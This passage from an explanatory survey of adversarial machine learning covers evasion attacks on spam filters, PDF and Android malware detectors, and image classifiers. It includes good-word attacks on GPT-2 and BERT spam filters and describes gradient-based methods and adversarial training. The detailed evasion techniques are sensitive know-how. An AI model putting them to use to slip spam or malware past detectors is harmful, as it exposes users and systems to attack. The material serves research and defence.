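The spam filters that Lowd and Meek attacked recorded only whether a word appeared in a message. An attacker cannot adjust a word's value gradually to land exactly on the threshold, so the line searches no longer work. It becomes hard even to find out whether a word's weight is positive or negative.

Suppose three words have weights 3, 5 and 8, a fourth has weight 0.5, and the filter blocks scores above 11. The fourth word changes the label only if the others add up to exactly 11, as 3 and 8 do. If the threshold were 12, no combination would reach it exactly, and the fourth word would never change the label. Finding such a combination among many weights is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard.

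The attacker doesn't need to solve this problem, since a word that never changes a label is of no use. Lowd and Meek's algorithm starts from the accepted message and works back towards the advertisement. It undoes any unnecessary change, and it replaces any two changes with a single different one if the filter still accepts the result. It stops when neither step is possible. If every change has the same cost, the final message contains at most twice the minimum number of changes.

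To see why, suppose the smallest disguise makes m changes and the current one makes more than 2m. The m changes together close the gap, so the best of them closes at least 1/m of it. Every change in the current disguise is necessary, so removing any one leaves at least 2m changes that together do not close the gap. If 2m of these are grouped into m pairs, at least one pair closes less than 1/m of the gap. The attacker can replace that pair with the best change from the smallest disguise, so the search cannot have finished. If the two disguises share some changes, the same argument applies to the rest.

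The search can still stop early. With a gap of 6, a disguise might consist of three changes worth 2 each when two changes worth 3 each would be enough. Undoing one change leaves a total of 4, and replacing two with one of the better changes gives 5. Neither reaches 6, so the attacker makes three changes instead of two.

### The test on Hotmail messages

Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, using almost 290,000 features. One was naive Bayes, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, or maxent, which also adds up weights but sets them to predict the labels directly. Both blocked 10 percent of legitimate mail, though Lowd and Meek attributed part of this to users' labelling mistakes.

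The simulated attacker could add or disguise only words from a list, and each change counted as 1. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each filter and word list.

| Filter and word list | Median words changed | Most words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 723 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Maxent, 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 49 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
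| Naive Bayes, 1,000 common words | 34 | 761 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maxent, 1,000 common words | 12 | 72 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Naive Bayes, 1,000 random words | 31 | 759 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maxent, 1,000 random words | 12 | 64 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The median disguise changed at most 17 percent more words than the smallest possible one, and the worst changed 50 percent more. Shorter word lists cut the median number of queries by a factor of ten or more and added only a few words to the typical disguise. These figures leave out the runs that failed at the start because the attacker could not find a sign witness by changing words in the body of the message. This happened in 16.3 percent of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6 percent against maxent. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could usually solve this problem by editing the subject line or starting from other messages.

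### Good-word attacks

Hundreds of thousands of queries are a lot for one message, so a spammer would rather have a list of innocent words to add to many different messages. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a companion paper Lowd and Meek published the same year, measured how many words that takes against the same kinds of filter. Maxent missed 31 percent less spam than naive Bayes, but it relied more heavily on individual words. Adding its single most innocent word moved the median blocked message 63 percent of the way to passing the filter, compared with 13 percent for naive Bayes.

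In a passive attack, the spammer guesses which words to add to a message, without testing them on the filter. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained them. Words common in ordinary English worked, but the spammer needed about 850 or more. The best guesses were words much more frequent in ordinary text than in spam. With news articles as the ordinary text, it took 112 of these words to get half the blocked spam past naive Bayes and 735 to get it past maxent. With Usenet discussion groups, it took 257 for naive Bayes and 149 for maxent.

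In an active attack, the spammer finds a message that is only just blocked, then adds dictionary words to it one at a time. Any word that gets the message through is a good word. A longer version also ranks the good words by pairing each one with a word typical of spam and checking whether the message still passes.

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maxent: words (queries) |
|---|---|---|
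| Best passive attack | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Active, first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Active, best good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Each entry is the number of added words that got half the blocked spam through. How many queries are worth making depends on the target. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 queries were reasonable for getting 10 million emails delivered, but even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts.

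Spammers can also hide the added words so that they don't put readers off. In *Exploring Content Concealment in Email*, Betts, Biddle and colleagues (2024) drew on an archive of more than eight million spam emails to study how senders use formatting code to hide text from recipients but not from filters. Lowd and Meek assumed a cost of 1 for each added word, but the cost of a hidden word is much lower. Betts and colleagues also describe how determined attackers can make what are in effect membership queries by sending variants of a message to inboxes they monitor.

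### Retraining and cutting off feedback

Lowd and Meek considered several defences. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer could copy whole paragraphs that contain the right words. If the filter gave random answers near the threshold, a spammer could repeat each query and average the results. Training maxent to use smaller weights forced the attacker to add 60 to 100 percent more words, but maxent was still easier to evade than naive Bayes.

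Retraining was the only defence that worked well. The spammer added up to 100 words to each spam message from a list of 1,000 good words. With the best words, naive Bayes let through 87 percent of the spam it had previously blocked, and maxent let through 99.9 percent. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on attacked messages, both blocked about as much attacked spam as they had blocked before the attack. But the spammer did not query the retrained filters to build a new list. Lowd and Meek said that the value of retraining depends on whether the operator or the spammer adapts faster.

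Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, replied in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). He accepted that active attacks work but argued that they are easy to stop by denying spammers feedback, such as bounced messages or remote images that reveal when someone opens an email. This is practical for a filter on a person's own computer but much harder for a public mail service, where the spammer can open an account and look in the inbox.

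He also cited an older argument by Paul Graham, an early advocate of these filters, that spammers cannot guess the most innocent words because they are the names of a user's friends and terms from the user's work. Lowd and Meek trained each filter on mail from many users, so they did not test this protection.

### Judging the parts of a message separately

Retraining helps only if new spam contains the same good words as the spam in the training data, as Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam Filters*, pointed out. They wanted a filter that could resist the attack without having seen it. Their method splits each email into parts and treats the whole email as spam if any part is spam. Under their model,

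P(email is legitimate) = the product of P(part is legitimate) over all its parts.

The most successful version sorts the words into three groups: typical of spam, neutral, and typical of legitimate mail. Suppose the groups have probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.99 of being legitimate. The email's probability is the product of these, 0.089. Adding good words can raise the last factor to at most 1, and the product to 0.09, whereas in an ordinary linear filter enough good words can cancel any number of bad ones.

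Jorgensen and colleagues trained the filters on ordinary mail and then added as many as 500 good words to half of the test spam. They adjusted each filter so that 90 percent of the messages it flagged were spam, and measured recall, the share of spam it caught.

| Filter | Recall, no added words | Recall, 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups of words | 0.963 | 0.927 |
| Email split into halves | 0.972 | 0.673 |
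| Logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Support vector machine | 0.984 | 0.531 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 |

Naive Bayes ended up with a recall of about 0.5, the same as a filter that catches all the unaltered spam and none of the altered half. The filter with three groups resisted the attack best but caught the least spam when there was no attack. Jorgensen and colleagues also tried discarding the neutral and legitimate-looking words. Adding good words then had no effect, but recall never rose above 0.757.

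Stronger attacks still succeeded. When the attacker knew which words the filter used and added all the good ones to every spam message, the three-group filter's recall fell to 0.743 and more than a fifth of the messages it flagged were legitimate. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters they tested to be defeated in practice. Their study also left out disguised spellings, which would attack the group of spam words directly.

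Good words can affect filters built on language models too. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, trained two older models, GPT-2 and BERT, as spam filters and attacked them with words chosen by attacking a support vector machine. On a collection of business email, the filters normally missed between 1 and 4 percent of spam. With 11 good words at the start of each message they missed all of it, but with the same words at the end they missed at most 5.4 percent. Tang and Li attribute the difference to early text influencing how a model processes the rest. However, their filters read only the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each message. Words at the start may have pushed the spam past that limit, and the filters would not have read words added to the end of a longer message.

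## Biggio et al. (2013): evading malware detectors by following the gradient

The spam attacks of 2004 and 2005 worked on linear filters, and Nelson and colleagues extended them only to certain curved boundaries. By 2013 some researchers believed that more complex classifiers were safer. Biggio and Roli recount that Šrndić and Laskov had just built a detector of malicious PDF files from a non-linear support vector machine (SVM), and that the most aggressive attack they could think of succeeded on only 0.025 percent of malicious files. Šrndić and Laskov suspected that the classifier's transformation of its features was too hard to invert.

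Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, showed that an attacker can use the gradient of a classifier's score to find the direction in which to change the features, without having to invert anything. The score must be differentiable, meaning that it has a well-defined slope at almost every point. The same method works on linear classifiers, non-linear SVMs and neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues independently found gradient-based attacks on image classifiers at about the same time, while trying to understand what neural networks had learned.

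### Minimising the score within a limit

The detector gives each file x a score g(x) and labels the file malicious if the score is 0 or higher. Starting from a malicious file x₀, the attacker tries to

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max.

Here d is a distance that reflects the attacker's effort, such as the number of words changed in an email, and d_max is the perturbation budget.

Lowd and Meek had looked for the smallest change that gets a message accepted. Such a message lies just across the boundary, so the operator can catch it by slightly adjusting the threshold. Biggio and colleagues therefore let the attacker use the whole budget to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

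Suppose a linear detector gives a malicious PDF a score of 1.8, and each added copy of some harmless keyword lowers the score by 0.4. The fifth copy takes the score below the threshold of 0, to −0.2, and the file passes. If the operator then lowers the threshold to −0.5, the detector catches the file again. An attacker who can add up to ten copies would have used all ten and reached −2.2, which still passes. The extra margin also helps an attacker who works on a surrogate, because the surrogate's boundary will not quite match the target's.

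### Descent and projection

The attack repeats a short loop:

1. Compute the gradient of the score at the current point and rescale it to length 1.
2. Take a step of fixed size in the opposite direction, which lowers the score.
3. If the new point is farther than d_max from the original, move it back to the edge of the permitted region. This move is the projection.
4. Stop when a step no longer lowers the score noticeably.

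Some features, such as keyword counts, take only whole numbers. The attacker then picks the neighbouring permitted point that best matches the direction of descent, provided it lowers the score. Image researchers later developed the same kind of iterative method independently, and it became their standard iterative attack, projected gradient descent (PGD).

For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, so it is the same at every input. The attack keeps adding the keyword with the most negative weight until its count reaches a limit, then moves on to the one with the next most negative weight.

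A non-linear SVM compares the file with its training examples. With the common RBF kernel, a measure of similarity that fades with distance, the score is

g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b.

The sum runs over the training examples xᵢ. The label yᵢ is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a legitimate one, αᵢ is a learned weight that is never negative, γ controls how quickly similarity fades, and b is a constant. The gradient is

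∇g(x) = −2γ Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ).

A step against this gradient moves the file away from malicious training examples and towards legitimate ones. Nearby examples have the most influence. The transformation behind the score is complex, but the attacker can compute the score's gradient with a one-line formula.

The neural networks in the study had a single hidden layer and an output g between 0 and 1. The gradient of g contains the factor g(1 − g), which is 0.25 when g is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when g is 0.999. The hidden units contribute similar factors. The output is therefore almost flat where the network is very confident, and a step there changes it so little that the loop stops.

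### The mimicry term

Descent can also fail because training shapes the score only where there are examples. In an empty region, the score may have a local minimum above 0. Every small step from there raises the score, so the attacker is stuck with a file that the detector catches. If the attacker is using a surrogate, its score in an empty region is also a poor guide to the target's score.

Biggio and colleagues added a term that rewards the file for resembling legitimate ones. The attacker now tries to

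minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h), subject to the same limit,

where the sum runs over n legitimate examples. This sum is a kernel density estimate, a rough measure of how common legitimate examples are around x. The bandwidth h sets how far each example's influence reaches, and λ sets the weight of the whole term. With h = 10, the value used for PDF files, a legitimate file five keywords away contributes e^−0.5, or 0.61, and one 40 keywords away contributes only 0.02. The new term has a slope towards nearby legitimate files even where the classifier's own score is flat, so descent can continue.

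The name "mimicry" comes from attacks that disguise malicious network traffic as normal traffic. The mimicry term in the objective diverts the attacker from the direction of steepest descent. Against a linear classifier, plain descent never stalls before it reaches a limit on the allowed changes, so mimicry only increases the number of changes. It is more useful against non-linear classifiers and against targets that the attacker knows only through a surrogate.

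In a demonstration on handwritten digits, the attack altered an image of a 3 so that a linear SVM would classify it as a 7. The total change in brightness was equivalent to turning about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. Without mimicry, the score fell quickly and the final image looked only slightly like a 7. Adding mimicry made the score fall more slowly but produced a recognisable blend of the two digits.

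### The PDF experiment

PDF files can contain scripts and even whole programs, which makes them convenient carriers for malware. Keywords in the file specify the type of each embedded object, and the detectors in the study used the counts of about 100 keywords as features. Deleting an object can corrupt a PDF, but the format allows anyone to append a new version with extra objects. The attacker could therefore only increase the counts, and its budget was the number of keywords it could add, up to 50.

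Biggio and colleagues took 500 malicious files from Contagio, a public malware collection, and 500 legitimate files from the web. They split the files at random into equal training and test sets, repeated this five times and averaged the results. For each detector, they measured the share of malicious files it missed when it wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of legitimate ones. Each test set had roughly 250 legitimate files, so 0.5 percent is only one or two files, and the exact miss rates are less reliable than the large differences between detectors.

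The study tested a white-box attacker and one with limited knowledge. The latter knew the features and the type of classifier, and trained a surrogate on 100 other files that the target classifier had labelled.

The linear SVM missed almost every malicious file once the attack had added 5 to 10 keywords. The attack usually began by adding copies of /Linearized, a keyword found mainly in legitimate PDFs. SVMs with the RBF kernel were somewhat harder to evade, but adding more keywords defeated them too. Attacks computed on the surrogate were only slightly less successful than white-box attacks. These conditions favoured transfer, since the surrogate was the same type of classifier as the target and was trained on files from the same source.

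Neural networks seemed much more robust, largely because the attack was weak. For most malicious files, plain descent stopped after a few steps because the score was flat, without finding an evasive version. Researchers later named this problem gradient masking. With the mimicry term added, the attack evaded the networks far more often, with or without knowledge of the trained model. Mimicry also helped against an RBF SVM, but it made the linear SVM harder to evade within the same budget.

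Biggio and colleagues suggested two defences. A developer could train the classifier to accept only files that closely resemble known legitimate ones, or could add attack samples to the training data. They expected either defence to block more legitimate files.

### From feature values to a working file

The gradient attack produces a list of feature values, but the attacker needs a file that has those values and still works as malware. Keyword counts are fairly easy to match, since the attacker can insert comments or pages with the right keywords. Many other features are harder to control.

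In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov, who had also worked on the 2013 paper, tested the method on PDFrate, a real website that estimated how likely an uploaded PDF was to be malicious. PDFrate used 202 features, of which its designers had described 135. The attackers found a safe way to change 68, about half of which they could only increase.

Their method exploited a difference in how PDFrate and ordinary PDF readers process a file. A PDF reader starts at the end of the file, where a section called the trailer gives the location of a table of the file's objects, and then jumps to that table. PDFrate instead searched the raw text from beginning to end, so it counted anything inserted between the table and the trailer, which a PDF reader would skip. If a file contained the keyword "obj" five times, inserting "obj obj" there raised PDFrate's count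 to seven without affecting how the file opened.

The features also depended on one another. In one example, the gradient attack's target length for the author's name was 0, but its targets for the characters in that name were two lower-case letters, one capital, three digits and five other characters. The author's name in the finished file had 11 characters. The target file size was −426,760 bytes, and the actual size was 26,782 bytes.

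*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) gives a notation for this gap. If x holds the original feature values and δ* is the change the attacker wants, the altered file has the values

x + δ* + η,

where η stands for the side effects. For the length of the author's name, δ* was 0 and η was 11. The attacker usually cannot work out η in advance, because there is no formula that leads from feature values back to a file. Researchers call an attack on the values alone a feature-space attack, and one that changes the actual file or program a problem-space attack.

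PDFrate's classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on each file. Its score changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so Šrndić and Laskov ran the gradient attack on an SVM surrogate and uploaded the resulting files to PDFrate. They started with 100 malicious PDFs from PDFrate's own training data, nearly all of which had a score of 100 percent. With a surrogate trained on files they had collected themselves, the median score fell to about 33 percent, even though the surrogate had only 61 percent accuracy on PDFrate's training data. A simpler attack, which copied the feature values of legitimate files, lowered the median to 28 percent when it used the original training data and learning algorithm. A separate analysis service confirmed that the altered files were still malicious.

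PDFrate's designers had already proposed a form of adversarial training. They expected attackers to give the most important features random values typical of legitimate files, and added such examples to the training data. When Šrndić and Laskov reproduced this defence, it worked against the expected attack, but accuracy on files altered by the copying attack was below 10 percent. Training on the copying attack restored the detector's resistance to it. The attack the designers expected had little effect when carried out on real files, partly because Šrndić and Laskov could change only five of the ten features they had selected for it.

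### Malware detectors in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests have concentrated on Android apps. An attacker can insert fragments of code from legitimate apps into malware, which adds harmless features without removing the malicious code. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, gave a white-box attacker up to 100 such fragments per app. The attack got at least 95.7 percent of previously detected malware past each of ten existing detectors, and 64.4 percent past the eleventh, RAMDA, a neural network designed to resist evasion. The figures were calculated from each fragment's recorded effect on the features, so they depend on the fragments combining as expected in a working app.

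Attackers with much less information can also evade detectors. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking program by trial and error on a surrogate detector. The program learned which fragments to add to an app and when to submit it to the target, which returned only a label. Its average success rate against seven detectors was 78.8 percent within 20 queries per app, over many combinations of surrogate and target. Apps that had already evaded the surrogate evaded the target only 43.3 percent of the time when sent without further changes.

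McFadden and colleagues then trained detectors over 15 rounds on apps attacked with either REPLICANT or APG, an older attack that always adds whichever fragment lowers the score most. The table gives the average share of malware that evaded the resulting detectors in white-box tests.

| Attack used in training | Evasion by REPLICANT | Evasion by APG |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

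APG tends to choose the same few fragments, so its examples give detectors little variety to train on. REPLICANT tries many combinations during its own training, which is probably why training detectors on its examples also protected them against APG.

This protection depended on the attacker having no new fragments. In another test, McFadden and colleagues used only half the fragments in training. REPLICANT evaded the hardened detectors 8.7 percent of the time when limited to the same half, and 91.3 percent when it had the full set. Šrndić and Laskov had seen the same weakness in PDFrate twelve years earlier.

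Adversarial training moderately reduced detection performance on unmodified apps, lowering the average F-measure in the first month of testing from 0.804 to 0.748. Ordinary change in apps and malware reduced performance far more. Over three years, the F-measure averaged 0.267 for detectors without adversarial training and 0.295 for those with it. Monthly retraining on newly labelled apps raised the average for adversarially trained detectors to 0.479, but it also raised the success rate of a white-box attack from 0.1 to 19.4 percent. Including attacked apps in the retraining kept that rate at 0.6 percent. However, the attacker in this comparison used a fixed strategy that did not adapt to the retrained detectors.

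Results on Windows malware give another reason to train on realistic attacks. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) examines detectors that adapt to new malware over time. Adversarial training on the original labelled data was essential for resisting PGD in feature space. Against an attack that modifies real programs, it helped only marginally and severely reduced detection of unmodified malware. The undefended detector was already surprisingly resistant to that attack.

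A detector can also be designed to be monotone, meaning that its score never falls when a file gains a feature. An attacker cannot get a malicious file past such a detector just by adding code. In the invented PDF example, a monotone detector could not give the harmless keyword a weight of −0.4. With a weight of 0, the malicious file would keep its score of 1.8 however many copies of the keyword the attacker added. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) builds on this property and points out that earlier guarantees covered only changes too small to be realistic for malware.

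The drawback is that harmless features no longer count in favour of legitimate apps. When Herzog and colleagues made every weight in one neural network non-negative, its F-measure on unmodified apps fell from 0.375 to 0.131. Their own detector, MalSets, converts each feature into a list of numbers, keeps the largest value in each position across all the app's features, and combines these maximums using non-negative weights. Adding a feature can raise a maximum but never lower it, so it cannot lower the app's malware score. Restricting the final weights reduced MalSets' F-measure by less, from 0.481 to 0.384, and none of the five attacks in the study evaded it. An attacker who can remove or disguise incriminating features, rather than only add harmless ones, may still succeed.

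Progress on PDFs is harder to judge because researchers still rely on old data. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (2025) compares a new detector with two earlier ones that had strongly resisted attack, but its baseline dataset is Contagio, the source of the malicious files in the 2013 experiment.

Most of these studies attack a single model, whereas commercial products usually combine several. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026), co-written with Biggio and Roli, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues built a three-stage system based on what companies disclose. It first compares a program with known malware, then applies a model to the file's contents, and finally runs uncertain cases in an isolated environment to observe their behaviour. The last stage takes several seconds per program, so the system skips it when the second stage is confident. An attacker can therefore avoid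 the last stage by making a file look harmless enough to the second. Ponte and colleagues found that this filtering made the system faster but easier to evade.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that Gmail's malware protection depended partly on a single neural network, and that attackers could fool this network with adversarial examples made on other models, changing just a few bytes of a file. Relatively simple defences made the network 75 percent more robust, even against attackers who used a lot of computing power to train more surrogate models with the same training pipeline.

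## Szegedy et al. (2013) and Goodfellow et al. (2014): image classifiers and the first adversarial training

Biggio and colleagues developed their gradient attack to test security software, whereas Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to know what image classifiers had learned. One of their methods was to look for the smallest change to an image that would make the classifier label it differently. The changes they found were almost invisible, although, according to Biggio and Roli, the team had expected to see changes to the background or to the shape of the object.

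### The smallest change that alters the label

For an image x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a chosen wrong label t, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the change δ that would

minimise ‖δ‖₂, subject to the network labelling x + δ as t and every pixel staying between 0 and 1.

A label changes abruptly, so it gives an optimiser no slope to follow. They therefore replaced the condition on the label with a loss, which falls gradually as the network becomes more confident in t:

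minimise c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t), with every pixel between 0 and 1.

A large c keeps the change small but may leave the label as it was, while a small c allows a change large enough to produce the new label. Szegedy and colleagues solved the problem for different values of c, looking for the one at which the label only just changed. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose method that uses gradients from several steps to estimate how the function curves. This would give the smallest possible change if the loss were convex, but neural network losses are not convex, so the method finds a small change that may not be the smallest.

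Szegedy et al. attacked several small classifiers trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 by 28 images of handwritten digits. They also attacked AlexNet, a network for classifying photographs from the ImageNet collection, and a network with about a billion parameters that had learned mostly from unlabelled YouTube images. The search succeeded on every image they tried.

To compare images of different sizes, Szegedy et al. divided the ℓ2 norm of the change by the square root of the number of pixels, which gives a typical change per pixel. The average was 0.058 for a digit network with two hidden layers of 100 units and 0.0065 for AlexNet. The AlexNet figure is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital photograph. Random noise did far less damage. Even when it made digits almost unreadable to people, about half still got the right label.

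Szegedy and colleagues then tested the altered digits on other networks. They split the MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B on the first half, with layers of different sizes, and network C on the second half, with the same layers as A. Of the digits altered to fool A, B misclassified 26.2 percent and C 5.9 percent. When they enlarged the same changes to 0.1 per pixel, the figures rose to 98 and 43 percent. Larger changes fooled the other networks more often, which is the benefit of the extra margin that Biggio and colleagues built into their attack. Random noise of either size caused errors on less than 3 percent of digits.

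These results ruled out random flaws particular to each network as the explanation. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of the input space that are too improbable to appear in a test set, yet lie close to almost every image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number.

Szegedy and colleagues also trained on a pool of adversarial examples, which they mixed into the ordinary training data, continually replacing some of the pool with new examples. On unmodified digits, a small network trained this way had a test error below 1.2 percent, compared with 1.6 percent when they only penalised large weights and about 1.3 percent with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The error fell only when they also altered the outputs of the hidden layers. They wanted better ordinary accuracy and did not report how well the trained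 network resisted attack.

### Who discovered adversarial examples

Many later papers date the subject from this work. Biggio and Roli call that a misconception and trace the first adversarial examples to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004 and 2005. Their case also rests on the gradient attack that Biggio and colleagues presented in September 2013, which included altered MNIST digits and a test on surrogate models. Szegedy and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 21 December that year. Biggio and Roli accept that the two groups worked in parallel, but they complain that deep-learning researchers later rediscovered surrogate models and iterative attacks that security researchers already had.

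The claim is sound for the attack itself. The discovery that imperceptible changes could make the best image classifiers of the day misclassify images was new, since Biggio and colleagues' altered digits were visibly different from the originals.

Security researchers wanted to know how much damage an attacker could do with a given amount of change, so Biggio and colleagues' attack used the whole budget. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to know how unstable a network was, so they minimised the change. Biggio and Roli argue that minimal changes suit the second purpose but not the first, because the average minimum change is a poor guide to the worst case. Suppose two classifiers both have an average minimum change of 0.10. Every image needs a change of exactly 0.10 to fool the first classifier, while half the images need 0.02 and half need 0.18 to fool the second. An attacker with a budget of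 0.05 can fool the first classifier on no images and the second on half of them.

### Many small changes in the same direction

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation for adversarial examples than pockets. Szegedy and colleagues had found that plain linear classifiers were vulnerable too, so the complexity of deep networks was unlikely to be the cause.

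A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b, where w is its list of weights. A change δ shifts the score by

w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ.

Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, each term is largest when δᵢ = ε × sign(wᵢ), so the attacker brightens pixels with positive weights and darkens those with negative ones. This raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is εmn for n pixels with mean absolute weight m.

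For an MNIST digit, n is 784. With a mean absolute weight of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the shift is

0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92.

Reversing every sign lowers the score by the same amount. An image with a score of 2, which the classifier assigns to the positive class with a probability of 0.88, drops to a score of −1.92 and a probability of 0.13. Each pixel contributes only a tiny part of this drop. If the attacker instead raised or lowered each pixel by 0.1 at random, most of the changes would cancel out. If every weight had a magnitude of 0.05, the score would typically shift by only 0.14.

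The ℓ∞ norm of the change stays at ε however many pixels there are, while the shift in the score grows with the number of pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With the same mean weight, changing each value by about 0.0005, much less than one brightness step, would shift the score by 3.92.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that neural networks were close enough to linear for the same attack to work. Developers had chosen units that behave almost linearly because such units are easier to train. A common type outputs the weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive, and zero otherwise.

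Close to an image x, the loss is approximately

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The gradient now plays the part of the weights, and the best change within the budget is

δ = ε × sign(g).

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It needs one backward pass per image, whereas the L-BFGS search needs many. On the toy spam filter from the first section, the gradient for the message (2, 1) was (−0.24, +0.12). With ε = 1, FGSM gives the change (−1, +1), the same two edits that got the message into the inbox.

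The table shows the results on undefended models. A softmax classifier is a linear classifier for several classes. In a maxout network, each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour images in ten classes.

| Model and data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
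| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The faster method makes larger changes. A budget of 0.25 is more than four times the typical change per pixel in the L-BFGS examples, and it is plainly visible on a digit. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it on the grounds that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the result. On ImageNet, an imperceptible budget of 0.007 was enough to make GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon.

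### The first practical adversarial training

For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the most harmful change exactly. If the label y is +1 or −1, the ordinary logistic loss is ln(1 + e^−y(w·x + b)). The worst change within the budget reduces y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the worst-case loss is

ln(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

In the example above, the worst-case loss is 2.06, compared with 0.13 without an attack. Minimising this loss solves the min-max problem directly and discourages large weights. Ordinary weight penalties also discourage large weights, but they apply however confident the classifier is, whereas the worst-case loss becomes small once an image is far enough from the boundary. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried a comparable penalty on the first layer of a maxout network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 left the network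 with more than 5 percent error on the training data.

Deep networks have no such formula, so they used FGSM to approximate the worst change and trained on the objective

αL(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)L(θ, x + ε sign(g), y), with α = 0.5.

The objective averages the loss on the original image and the loss on the attacked copy with its correct label. At each update, the algorithm makes new attacked copies using the current parameters, but it treats them as fixed while it adjusts those parameters. The sign function is flat except where it jumps, so its slope can't be used to predict how the attack will change when the parameters change.

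Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on maxout networks and MNIST. They enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used the error on attacked validation images to decide when to stop training. On unmodified digits, the larger network had an error of 1.14 percent with ordinary training and an average of 0.78 percent with adversarial training. The errors on attacked digits were as follows:

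| FGSM examples made on | Error of the undefended network | Error of the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| The undefended network | 89.4% | 19.6% |
| The adversarially trained network | 40.9% | 17.9% |

Training on random noise of the same size gave almost no protection. Networks trained that way still misclassified 86.2 or 90.4 percent of attacked digits, depending on the kind of noise, because random changes mostly cancel out and rarely produce a difficult image.

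In the right-hand column, the white-box attack did slightly worse than the transferred one, with an error rate of 17.9 percent against 19.6. It should have done at least as well, because an attacker who knows the trained network's parameters can always ignore them and use examples made on the undefended network. FGSM was therefore missing some errors within its budget, as would happen if training had made the network's gradients less informative without removing the adversarial examples nearby. The difference is too small to prove this, and Goodfellow and colleagues did not remark on it. But Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that later researchers traced the defence's apparent white-box robustness to gradient masking. Goodfellow and colleagues also reported no iterative attack on the trained network, and its average confidence when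 it made a mistake was still 81.4 percent.

### The case for linearity

The success of FGSM was evidence for the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that when they moved an image steadily along the FGSM direction, the score for each class changed almost linearly and the wrong label persisted over a wide range. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets.

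The linear explanation also suggested why adversarial examples transfer. If the direction of the perturbation matters more than the exact point, it only has to point roughly the right way for the second model, and models trained on the same task tend to learn similar weights. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues took digits that fooled a maxout network and gave them to two simpler models, a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point. When both models in a comparison were wrong, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6 percent of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3 percent of the time. The RBF network is nonlinear, yet its rate is far above the 11 percent expected from guessing among nine wrong digits, so linearity may not be the whole reason.

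The RBF network misclassified 55.4 percent of attacked digits, but with an average confidence of only 1.2 percent. Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper networks of this kind to be accurate, and they suspected that ease of training conflicts with resistance to attack. Averaging twelve maxout networks did not help much, since an attack on the whole ensemble produced an error rate of 91.1 percent.

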